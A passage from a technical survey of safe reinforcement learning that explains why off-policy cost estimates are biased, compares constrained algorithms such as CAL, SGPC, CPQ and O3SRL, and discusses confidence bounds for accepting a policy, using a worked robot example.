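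Their explanation is that when there are too many states for any to recur in the data, an evaluator has to merge states to which every function in the class assigns the same values. The merged problem can have much worse coverage than the real one. In their example, the candidate policy leaves a pair of states within two steps, but after merging it appears to stay there for most of the run. The share of recorded states in that pair roughly halves at each step, so there are soon almost no relevant records.

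Jia and colleagues make complete trajectories uninformative too by repeating each step many times and letting one of the recorded actions redraw the state at random. This breaks the connection between the early and late parts of a trajectory.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* gives a positive result under the stronger assumption that a linear critic can represent every policy's value function. The evaluator must also know the behaviour policy. The table shows when polynomially many records are enough, assuming good coverage of everything that any policy could do.

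| What the function class contains | Separate transitions | Complete trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's value function | No | No |
| Every policy's value function | No | No |
| Every policy's value function, in linear form | No | Yes |
| The target of every regression (Bellman completeness) | Yes | Yes |

In the linear case, the number of trajectories needed grows as C⁵H⁷d³/ε², where C is the concentrability coefficient and ε the permitted error. For the robot, C is 4 and H is 10, so C⁵H⁷ alone is about 10 billion. The theorem shows that this number need not grow exponentially, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

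Other conditions also make evaluation tractable. Wang and colleagues analyse FQE with a linear critic and bound its squared error by an expression that includes the product of one mismatch factor per step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies the bound by 117, and a factor of 2 by about 10¹⁵. Foster and colleagues mention methods that require either a second function class containing the visit ratios or data that cover every possible next state, including those no policy reaches from the start. They also note that their negative result depends on random transitions, because good coverage and a class containing the true value function are enough when transitions are deterministic.

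Learning a policy can require stronger assumptions than evaluating one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that Bellman completeness and a function class containing the optimal value function are not enough for efficient learning when the data have only partial coverage.

These negative results all concern worst cases, and the robot's problem is much easier. They show that good data coverage and a large enough neural network don't justify an estimate on their own. The stronger conditions are also difficult to check. Jiang and Li point out that it is generally impossible to estimate how well a function class can approximate the truth.

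### Hidden influences on the recorded actions

Estimates can also be wrong because the records omit something that influenced the old policy's choices, such as the weather in the earlier example of human drivers. This problem, called hidden confounding, can occur even if every action appears often in every recorded state.

Suppose half of the drivers' runs were on wet roads, and the drivers went fast at 80 percent of crossings on dry roads and 20 percent on wet ones. Driving fast while hurried causes a collision with probability 0.008 on dry roads and 0.032 on wet roads. The candidate drives fast with probability 0.9 in any weather, so its collision probability when it drives fast while hurried averages 0.02, and its cost is still 0.1458.

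Of the recorded fast drives while hurried, 16 out of 17 were on dry roads. FQE therefore learns a collision probability of 0.0094 and estimates the candidate's cost as 0.069, less than half the true value. If the records included the weather, a fast crossing would have a ratio of about 1.1 on dry roads and 4.5 on wet roads, and reweighting would give the correct cost.

The owner might notice that something is missing, because most runs would have either about eight fast crossings or about two. But the hidden factor might instead change at every crossing, like a pedestrian only the driver could see. With the same probabilities, fast and slow crossings would then look like independent coin tosses, and the estimate would be 0.093, which is also below the limit.

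When the data can't rule out a hidden factor, an evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong it would have to be to change the decision. If the estimate is 0.069, the true cost would have to be 1.9 times as high for the candidate to exceed the limit. The owner can consider whether the weather, or anything else the drivers saw, could plausibly have had such a large effect. Hidden factors aren't a problem if a program chose the recorded actions and the records include all of its inputs.

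### What the benchmarks measure

Theory doesn't give a fixed ranking of estimators. In their paper on conditional importance sampling, Liu and colleagues calculated exact variances for three two-step problems with deterministic transitions. The last column uses the exact state-action visitation ratio.

| Problem | Trajectory-wise | Step-wise | Visit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.200 |
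| B | 0.542 | 0.453 | 0.520 |
| C | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.320 |

In problem C, the method that should be best has the highest variance, again because of covariance between steps. The advantage of visit ratios is clearer when horizons are long. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of visit-ratio estimates can grow as slowly as the square of the horizon.

No estimator was best overall in larger comparisons either. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin et al., 2019) varied conditions such as the horizon, the difference between the policies and the randomness of the environment. The doubly robust correction, for example, improved FQE in some settings but not others. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu et al., 2021) provides stored data from simulated control tasks and a set of policies to evaluate. It scores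 estimators by their absolute error, how well they rank the policies, and how much return a user loses by choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

The more recent comparisons also don't show which estimator is best for rare costs. The comparison by Deng and colleagues favoured FQE and the one by Che and colleagues favoured a visit-ratio method, but each group was testing its own method.

Real data rarely include the true value of a candidate policy, so Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to records of emails to potential donors and used its results as the truth. They tested a variant of the doubly robust estimator that also removes the variance due to random next states, but is biased by errors in its transition probabilities. The variant was the most accurate estimator in every comparison, including with weighted importance sampling when the policies differed greatly and with a fitted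 model when they were similar. But the test was favourable to the variant, because its transition model had the same form as the simulator. The variant would not help the robot's owner, because the robot's action determines its next state and only the collisions are random.

These comparisons mostly concern reward, and none tests whether an estimator puts a policy on the correct side of a cost limit. Le and colleagues compared estimates of constraint costs, but for only one policy per task. Benchmarks for constrained learning set cost limits, but they usually measure a learned policy's cost by running it in a simulator, so they test the learning algorithm rather than an estimator.

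A more useful test would include many policies with costs slightly above and below a limit, and count how often each estimator leads to accepting an infeasible policy or rejecting a feasible one. An average error of 10 percent might look good in an ordinary benchmark, but it is almost as large as the 12 percent by which the robot's candidate policy exceeds its limit.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the true cost

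An evaluator with only stored data can test an estimator on the old policy, whose cost is known, but the critic that did not account for whether the robot was hurried would pass this test.

Another option is to set some records aside and choose the critic with the smallest squared one-step error on them. This error is the difference between the critic's prediction for a state and its target, which is the observed cost plus the critic's prediction for the next state. The squared error reflects chance as well as the critic's mistakes. When next states are random, it can favour critics that predict similar costs everywhere, because their targets vary less.

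Even without that problem, the difference in squared error between a correct critic and a wrong one can be tiny. Suppose one critic uses the correct collision probability of 0.02 and another uses 0.0165. The second critic's estimate is 0.12, which would lead the owner to accept the candidate. The two critics' expected squared errors differ by less than 0.1 percent. With 1,000 runs set aside, the wrong critic would have the smaller error more than a quarter of the time.

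The evaluator can also build a simulator from the records, calculate the candidate's cost in it, and choose the estimator that comes closest to that cost using simulated data. This can show whether an estimator has too much variance for the horizon and the number of runs. It can't reveal an error that the simulator shares, such as a missing state or a hidden factor. If the simulator's collision probability is too low, an estimator can match the simulated cost exactly and still lead the evaluator to accept an infeasible policy.

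## Why trained policies exceed their estimated cost

An estimator can be right on average for every fixed policy and still underestimate the cost of the policy that training produces. Training searches through many policies and favours those with low estimated costs. Some of those estimates are low only by chance, so the selected policy tends to cost more than its estimate.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

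Suppose the robot's owner has 20 candidate policies, each with a true cost of 0.1458. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 0.02. If the owner picks the policy with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 0.108. The more candidates there are, the lower it gets:

| Candidates | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that it is below the limit of 0.13 |
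|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.108 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.096 | almost 100% |

The general inequality is

E[min_π Ĵ_C(π)] ≤ min_π J_C(π)

For any policy π, the lowest estimate is never higher than π's own estimate, so its average can't exceed J_C(π). The average therefore can't exceed even the lowest true cost. The effect is small if the true costs differ by much more than the errors, because the same policy then nearly always has the lowest estimate.

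Comparing estimates with a limit is also a form of selection. If the owner estimates the cost of p = 0.9 many times, the estimates below 0.13 average 0.119.

A constrained learner maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. It therefore tends to select policies whose reward the critics overestimate and whose cost they underestimate, as Li and Kooij point out. A larger λ strengthens the selection for low estimated cost.

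An owner can remove this bias by re-estimating the chosen policy's cost from records that weren't used to choose it. For the winner among the 20 candidates, the new estimate would average 0.1458. But a learner that updates its policy thousands of times can't set aside new records for every update.

### How a cost critic compounds the error

A cost critic learns from its own predictions, so errors from one step carry over to earlier steps. Suppose each crossing has two equally dangerous lanes. The critic predicts a collision probability for driving fast in each lane while hurried, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.004. The learner sends the robot into the lane with the lower prediction, and that prediction is 0.0023 too low on average.

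That prediction becomes part of the target for the previous crossing, where the robot again takes the lane that looks safer. With p = 0.9, the robot drives fast while hurried 7.29 times per run, so the estimate for the whole route is about 0.0165 too low. The estimate is 0.129, just within the limit, although neither lane is safer. In a long task with γ = 0.99, predictions too low by 0.001 at every step would make the total too low by 0.1.

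Off-policy learners add to the problem by reusing old data. They store transitions from all their earlier policies in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which greatly reduces the number of new runs they need. But the critic's targets require a prediction for the action the current policy would take next. If the older policies rarely took that action, the critic has little data on it and its errors are larger. In the example with 20 candidates, doubling the standard error would lower the average winning estimate from 0.108 to 0.071.

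The buffer can also distort the update of λ. In the standard off-policy version that *SGPC* describes, the learner compares the limit with the critic's average prediction over stored states, which come from all parts of a run. On the robot's short route, this average would be too low even with a perfect critic, because part of the risk is already past in most of those states. For p = 0.9, the average would be 0.087 over states from its own runs and 0.081 over states recorded at p = 0.5. Tasks with no fixed end are less affected, because about the same future cost remains at every step.

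On-policy learners can avoid much of this problem by measuring the current policy's cost on fresh runs and using the result to update λ.

### Measured underestimation

Wu and colleagues measured the error in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, which adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm. During training on two simulated tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's predictions. The critic severely underestimated the cost on both tasks, and the policies satisfied the constraints poorly.

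The comparison measures the critic's total error, so it doesn't show how much comes from selection and how much from a poor fit to old data. It also works only when costs are fairly common. For the robot, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.038, too large to reveal an error of 0.0165.

In *SGPC*'s experiments, SAC-Lag's average cost after training was above its limit on four of eight tasks and within it on the other four.

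### An upper estimate from several critics

To counter the underestimation, Wu and colleagues developed conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL). It trains several cost critics on the same data from different random initial weights, and replaces the single prediction with

upper estimate = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation

If four critics predict costs of 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 for the robot's candidate, their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.011. The mean is within the limit, but the upper estimate is 0.131 with k = 0.5 and 0.147 with k = 2. Using the upper estimate steers the learner away from actions on which the critics disagree.

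The critics' disagreement indicates where data are scarce but doesn't reveal errors they share. If the records omit whether the robot was hurried, all four critics will converge to 0.081 and the margin will disappear. The upper estimate is therefore not a confidence bound with a stated error probability.

A safety margin also reduces reward. If the upper estimate were always 10 percent above the true cost, the robot would have to lower p from 0.85 to 0.81 and would make about 0.4 fewer fast crossings per run.

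The other part of CAL is meant to shrink this margin over time. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. In the policy update, this has the effect of replacing λ with

max(0, λ + h × (upper estimate − d))

where h sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 33 and h = 1,000, an upper estimate of 0.147 raises the weight to 50 at once, and an upper estimate of 0.11 lowers it to 13. The correction that CSPO adds to λ acts only above the limit. CAL's correction works in both directions, so a λ left over from earlier violations doesn't keep the policy slower than necessary.

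Wu and colleagues prove that with a large enough h, the policy and λ change more and more slowly near a locally optimal policy. A steadier policy collects more data about similar behaviour, so the critics' estimates should become more similar and the margin should shrink. In two test tasks, both the overestimate and the spread of the critics' estimates decreased during training.

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on navigation tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, with six training runs per task. CAL reached about the same reward and constraint satisfaction as leading on-policy methods while using far fewer samples. Without the margin (k = 0), it violated the constraint much more often, and on two navigation tasks (PointButton2 and CarButton1) it never settled on a policy within the limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward. Performance swung widely with h = 0, and setting h too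 high slowed the improvement in reward.

Early in training on PointButton2, even the upper estimate was no higher than the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. The robot's collisions are rare too, so its owner couldn't rely on the margin until the records contained a fair number of collisions.

The advertising test gives an idea of the effect outside simulation. Over four weeks, the platform placed bids for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 in normalised units but still missed 17.3 percent of the targets. The next best algorithm, CUP, brought in 96 and missed 19.5 percent.

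### Worst-case critics and remembered danger

Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) in 2021. Instead of the average cost over all outcomes, it limits the average over the costliest share of them, known as the conditional value at risk. Suppose the robot's owner applied the limit of 0.13 to the costliest half of the runs. All collisions fall in that half, so its average cost is twice the overall average, which could then be at most 0.065. The robot would have to lower p to 0.60, making 6 fast crossings per run instead of 8.5.

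WCSAC's worst-case estimate leaves a large margin for error, but the margin depends on how much costs vary by chance, not on how uncertain the critic is. If the critic underestimates every collision probability by 18 percent, the worst-case figure for the robot is also 18 percent too low. In the advertising test of Wu and colleagues, WCSAC brought in payments of 0 in the third week and 26 in the fourth, and missed 22.6 and 22.7 percent of the targets. It was among the methods that lost the most revenue, and it was no safer than CAL.

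MICE, which Shiqing Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an artificial cost near them, so the critic overestimates the risk there. The original version is on-policy, but Li and Kooij note that off-policy methods could in principle use the same idea.

If the robot's trainer added 0.005 to the cost of every fast drive while hurried, the estimated cost of the policy with p = 0.9 would rise to 0.182. The fastest policy that appeared to meet the limit would have p = 0.76 and would make about 0.9 fewer fast crossings per run. The critic could then underestimate the collision probability by up to 0.005 without making an infeasible policy look feasible. This protection starts only after the agent has entered unsafe states and stored them in memory.

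### Truncated quantiles and bounded exploration

Li and Kooij's COX-Q algorithm changes both the cost estimate and data collection. Each of its cost critics predicts a set of quantiles, which together describe the distribution of future cost. To estimate cost, the algorithm pools the quantiles from all the critics, drops the lowest few and averages the rest.

Suppose the pool for the robot has 50 values, of which 44 are 0 and 6 are 1. Their average of 0.12 is within the limit. Dropping the five lowest values raises the average to 6/45 = 0.133, and the policy appears infeasible. Dropping more values makes the correction larger.

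An agent trained with COX-Q collects data by trying actions that might earn more reward than those its current policy would choose. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q changes the action only in directions predicted to increase reward without increasing cost. Otherwise, it limits the size of the change so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. It also makes smaller changes when costs in recent runs have been too high. Li and Kooij acknowledge that the control of predicted cost fails if the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

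The experiments used four simulated robots with a cost limit of 5 per episode, where each step above a speed limit added 1 to the cost. Test costs quickly fell to almost zero, and costs during data collection stayed near or below the limit for most of training. On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the critics' bias approached zero, and costs during data collection and testing settled below the limit.

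Dropping low values slowed learning on the navigation tasks, where both costs and large rewards are rare. Li and Kooij therefore kept all the values and used a worst-case estimate like WCSAC's. The critics still underestimated the cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the limit. Changing the exploration method made little difference on these tasks, so Li and Kooij conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

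The driving test shows that safer final policies don't always come from safer training. It measures a final policy's safety by collisions in 2,000 test runs, and training safety by collisions and road departures during data collection.

| Scenario | SAC-Lag, test | CAL, test | COX-Q, test | SAC-Lag, training | CAL, training | COX-Q, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
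| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 | 1,755 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions of these three algorithms, but it had more unsafe events than CAL during training in every scenario. Each algorithm had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

None of the trained policies came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01, which Li and Kooij set low to keep the constraint active. Each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 10. Even at the intersection, where COX-Q had 12 collisions and 2 departures, its average undiscounted cost was 0.07.

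### Guiding the policy towards safer actions

SGPC leaves the cost critic as it is and changes how the policy learns from it. For each stored state in a training batch, the algorithm generates 15 or 63 random variations of the policy's action. It compares them with the original action and picks the one that best combines a small change with a small predicted excess over the cost limit. If it picks a variation, a penalty pulls the policy towards that variation.

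The penalty has its own multiplier, which rises whenever the search finds a safer action. *SGPC* attributes much of the instability of Lagrangian methods to the multiplier λ, which falls once the policy is safe, so maximizing reward can push the policy back over the limit. The penalty's multiplier never falls, so the full penalty returns as soon as the search finds another safer action.

The search can select actions whose predicted cost is low only by chance, so their true cost may be higher than predicted. SGPC partly corrects for this by subtracting from every prediction the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average cost observed in recent runs. If the robot's critic predicted 0.12 on average and recent runs cost 0.146, every prediction would rise by 0.026. The paper describes this as a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different amounts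 of remaining time. Shifting every prediction by the same amount also can't correct errors that differ between actions.

The following results are for a cost limit of 25. They average 500 test episodes, 100 for each of five training runs.

| Task | SAC-Lag reward | SAC-Lag cost | SAC-SGPC reward | SAC-SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 | 22.1 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,322 | 195.3 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
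| Hopper | 932 | 17.1 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 | 0.5 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

SGPC's policies stayed within the limit on all eight tasks and often earned more reward, probably because training was more stable. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, their cost was little more than half the limit, and they earned about 10 percent less reward than SAC-Lag, whose policies were slightly over the limit. With a limit of 5 on PointGoal1, SAC-SGPC earned a reward of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, while a Lagrangian method with a different rule for λ earned 22.8 at a cost of 3.4.

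These experiments don't include CAL, WCSAC or COX-Q, so they don't show which remedy gives up the least reward for a given level of safety.

### Pessimism with fixed records

If an agent that still collects data underestimates the cost of an action and takes it, the new data can correct the critic. An agent trained on a fixed dataset gets no such correction, so it can settle on actions whose estimated cost is low only because the dataset contains nothing about them.

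*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduces CPQ, an algorithm that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. CPQ first trains a neural network to recognise which actions are typical of the records in each state. It then trains a cost critic with the usual targets, plus a term that raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions until it averages at least 1.5 times the limit.

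The inflated critic no longer estimates the policy's cost, and Xu and colleagues found that it worked badly in a Lagrangian. CPQ uses it as a filter instead. When computing the reward critic's targets, CPQ counts future reward only if the next action's predicted cost is within the limit. The policy then maximises the filtered reward.

Suppose the robot's records contain no fast driving while hurried. Fitted Q evaluation would estimate the cost of such driving at 0, but CPQ would raise the estimate to about 0.195 and rule out such driving. The robot could then make only 5 fast crossings per run instead of 8.5, the same limit it would have if no collisions were allowed.

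A common form of pessimism for rewards would work less well for costs. Conservative Q-learning, an earlier method, lowers the predicted reward of the policy's actions relative to those in the records. Similarly raising the predicted cost of all the policy's actions would also penalise actions that the records cover well. CPQ therefore raises the cost only for actions that its detector flags. Xu and colleagues also use the lower of two critics' predictions for reward as a precaution, but not for cost, because it would lead to underestimation.

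Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Half of the 2 million recorded transitions came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than two Lagrangian methods for fixed data. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the detector misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues also adapted Le and colleagues' algorithm to continuous actions, but it diverged on all three robots because of large errors for actions outside the data.

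CPQ's safety guarantee applies to the predicted cost, which equals the true cost only if the critic is accurate for familiar actions. The table below, from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compares CPQ, COptiDICE (the constrained method based on visit ratios), and O3SRL (the paper's own algorithm) under a strict cost limit of 5. Costs are multiples of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation, and rewards are normalised.

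| Task | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | COptiDICE reward | COptiDICE cost | O3SRL reward | O3SRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.53 | 10.83 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.29 | 2.35 | 0.68 | 15.02 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 9.41 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
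| CarCircle | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 10.82 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 3.68 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 17.40 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

CPQ exceeded the cost limit on three tasks and earned near-zero or negative reward on three others. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions therefore did not guarantee a safe policy or reliably allow a useful one.

### Learning without a separate cost estimate

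O3SRL is based on the view that a learner should not rely on off-policy evaluation (OPE) of cost at all. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that OPE is unstable and that errors build up when it is repeated in every round. With one constraint, the algorithm of Le and colleagues needs four OPE evaluations per round.

O3SRL chooses λ from a short list of values, five in the main experiments, ranging from 0 to 5. In each round it does the following:

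1. Draw a value of λ according to the current probabilities.
2. Give every recorded transition the combined reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d).
3. Improve the policy for this reward with a few steps of an ordinary offline learning algorithm, and obtain an estimate V of the policy's value.
4. Multiply the probability of the chosen λ by exp(−ηV/P(λ)), where P(λ) is its current probability and η a step size, then rescale all the probabilities.

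V estimates the Lagrangian, J − λ(J_C − d), and the algorithm becomes less likely to try a value of λ that gives a high Lagrangian. For the robot at p = 0.9, the Lagrangian is 9 with λ = 0 and 8.37 with λ = 40, so the algorithm shifts towards the higher penalty. At p = 0.8, the Lagrangian is 8 with λ = 0 and 8.59 with λ = 40, so it shifts towards no penalty. Dividing by P(λ) compensates for the algorithm trying some values less often than others.

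This replaces a separate estimate of J_C with a comparison between combined values, but it still requires a cost label for every recorded transition and the limit d, which is part of the combined reward. The theory also assumes that V is right on average. But V is an off-policy estimate for a policy that the learner chose because its estimated value was high, so selection can bias it too.

Errors in the cost are harmful, unlike an error that raises V equally for every λ. If V reflected a cost of 0.12 for p = 0.9 instead of 0.1458, the Lagrangian at λ = 40 would appear to be 9.4. The algorithm would then shift towards applying no penalty to an infeasible policy, as an ordinary Lagrangian method would. O3SRL avoids the instability of repeated OPE, but it still needs accurate cost information near the limit.

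The designer must also know roughly how large λ has to be. For the robot, which needs a λ of about 32.7, a maximum of 5 would be far too low. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with a maximum λ of 2 exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks, by a factor of 13 on DroneCircle. With a maximum of 10, they met the limit on all eight, but the reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.49 to 0.37. The spacing of the λ values also mattered, since five evenly spaced values from 0 to 5 gave a cost of almost twice the limit on DroneRun.

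The paper found these effects by running the policies in a simulator. It argues against tuning a single fixed λ because that would require such runs, but someone who has only records would face the same difficulty in choosing the range and spacing of the list.

Even so, the results are a serious challenge to methods that estimate cost separately. Of the nine algorithms compared, only O3SRL had an average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. It also met a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks.

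These averages cover three training runs per task, but an owner would deploy only one policy. On DroneRun, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if one policy's cost was about twice the limit and the other two had almost no cost. O3SRL doesn't estimate the cost of the policy it returns, so an owner with only the records would need some other way to tell which of the three was unsafe.

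## Confidence bounds and the decision to accept a policy

An owner who has only records can keep some of them out of training and use them to test the finished policy. The test calculates an upper confidence bound U on the policy's cost, and the owner accepts the policy only if

U ≤ d

A 95 percent upper bound U falls below the true cost in at most 5 percent of data sets. An infeasible policy has a true cost above d, so it can pass only if U falls below that cost. The owner therefore accepts any given infeasible policy at most 5 percent of the time. This permitted error rate is written δ. Nothing limits how often the test rejects a feasible policy.

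Suppose the robot's owner knows that only the current and previous actions affect a collision, and weights each recorded collision by the importance ratios for those two actions. A common approximate upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The table shows how this test would work with 1,000 recorded runs at p = 0.5.

| Candidate | True cost | Typical upper bound | Chance of acceptance |
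|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 92% |
| p = 0.8 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 26% |
| p = 0.85 | 0.130 | 0.162 | 8% |
| p = 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 1% |

The owner would usually accept p = 0.7, which makes two more fast crossings per run than the old policy. The policy with p = 0.8 is also feasible, but the test rejects it about three times in four, and accepting it half of the time would take about 3,700 recorded runs. The policy with p = 0.85 has a cost of 0.13005, just over the limit, and the test wrongly accepts it nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5. This happens because the bound is only approximate, and data sets with few collisions produce both a low estimate and a small standard error.

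Even with a low error rate, many accepted policies can be infeasible. If 90 of 100 proposed policies had p = 0.9 and the other ten had p = 0.8, the owner would accept about one of the 90 and between two and three of the ten, so about three in ten accepted policies would be infeasible.

### Why the simplest bound fails

Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact bound and requires only that the values are independent and lie within a known range. For values between 0 and b, the upper bound is

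U = Ĵ_C(π) + b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

In the trajectory-wise estimator, each value is a run's weight times its cost. The largest possible weight is 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 and a run can have at most nine collisions, so b is about 3,213. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0387, and the bound adds about 124 to an estimate that the owner wants to compare with 0.13. This bound is useless because no policy can have a cost above 9 per run. Running the candidate itself 1,000 times would reduce b to 9, but the bound would still add 0.35 to the estimate.

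*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a better bound for the expected return and compares it with three older ones on 100,000 trajectories of a simplified 20-step mountain-car task. With returns scaled to between 0 and 1, importance sampling gave an estimate of 0.191. A single weighted return could have been as large as 2.5 billion, but the largest in the data was about 316.

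| Bound | What it depends on | 95% lower bound on return |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Sample variance, and largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Sample variance after cutting off large values | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound also requires that a single behaviour policy produced all the data, which the other three don't.

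### Cutting off large weights

The bound of Thomas and colleagues replaces every weighted return X_i that exceeds a threshold c with c itself. Writing Y_i = min(X_i, c), the lower bound is

mean of Y − 7c × ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) × s²/n)

where s² is the sample variance of Y. Returns are non-negative, so cutting off large values can only lower the mean. Any lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on the expected return. The largest possible weight no longer matters, because c has taken its place.

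The second term is large if c is too high, and the mean of Y falls far below the true return if c is too low. In the mountain-car data, the best value of c was around 100. The evaluator has to choose c using data that don't go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) describes truncation as hard to tune, with no good practical solutions. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes new thresholds and reports more accurate estimates than ordinary importance sampling on a letter-recognition task with 26 actions. That task has only one decision per record, so the weights aren't multiplied across time steps.

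### Turning the bound around for cost

Truncation is unsafe if the evaluator applies it directly to cost. Cutting off large weighted costs lowers their mean, and an upper bound on the lower mean may be below the true cost. The evaluator can avoid this by treating the amount by which a run stays below the maximum cost as a return. If C_max is the largest possible cost of a run, then

J_C(π) = C_max − E_μ[w × (C_max − C)]

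A lower bound on the expectation on the right gives an upper bound on the policy cost. Truncation now errs on the safe side.

The change also protects against missing actions. Thomas and colleagues prove that if the behaviour policy never takes some of the candidate's actions, the importance sampling estimate of a non-negative return can only be too low on average. Their lower bound on return therefore stays valid, but the same error makes a direct estimate of cost too optimistic. In the earlier example, where the supervisor always slowed the robot down after a fast crossing, the direct estimate for p = 0.9 was 0. The reversed estimate is almost 9, the highest cost possible, because the average weight is close to zero. The owner would rightly reject the policy, because the records contain nothing about its dangerous action.

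The reversed estimate is much noisier than the direct one. In the direct estimate, runs without a collision contribute 0 whatever their weights are. In the reversed estimate they contribute nine times their weight, so random variation in the weights affects the result even if no run has a collision. To bring the typical bound for p = 0.8 down to the limit, the owner would need nearly 60 million recorded runs with the reversed bound of Thomas and colleagues, or 6.7 billion with Hoeffding's. If the owner knows which two ratios matter and accepts an approximate bound, they need only the 3,700 runs mentioned above.

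### Approximate bounds

Strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, as Jiang and Li note, so many evaluators use approximations. The most common comes from Student's t-test:

U = Ĵ_C(π) + t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted costs and t is about 1.65 for a 95 percent bound with many records. The formula assumes that the average of the weighted costs follows a normal distribution, which becomes accurate only with enough data.

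The bootstrap avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws n values at random from the data, with replacement, averages them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the averages gives the bound. A version called BCa corrects for bias and skew.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares these bounds on samples from a skewed distribution chosen to resemble weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials for each sample size, the exact truncated bound never exceeded the true mean, although its permitted error rate was 5 percent. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent in small samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5 percent at all sample sizes.

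These results are for lower bounds. Samples that lack the rare large values give averages that are too low, which makes a lower bound conservative but can put an upper bound below the true cost. If the robot's owner applied the t-test to the trajectory-wise cost estimate for p = 0.9, the upper bound would fall below the limit in about a third of data sets with 1,000 runs, although the nominal error rate is 5 percent.

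The bootstrap can't correct this, because it only reuses values that are already in the data. In 23 percent of data sets, no run with nine or ten fast crossings has a collision, so no resample of those data sets can contain such a run with a collision. Runs with that many fast crossings and a collision account for about four fifths of the candidate's cost. The owner would accept p = 0.9 in practically all of the data sets that lack them.

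Applying the t-test to C_max − C makes it err toward rejecting policies again, but the test then has very little power. With 1,000 records, it would reject the policy with p = 0.55 about four times in five, even though that policy's cost is less than half the limit.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment to get bounds from less data than importance sampling needs. For the robot, the owner would fit a simulator to each resample and calculate the candidate's cost in it, using the simulator's assumptions about the state. But the bounds are approximate, and if all the simulators omit the same part of the state, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

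### Separating the proposal from the test

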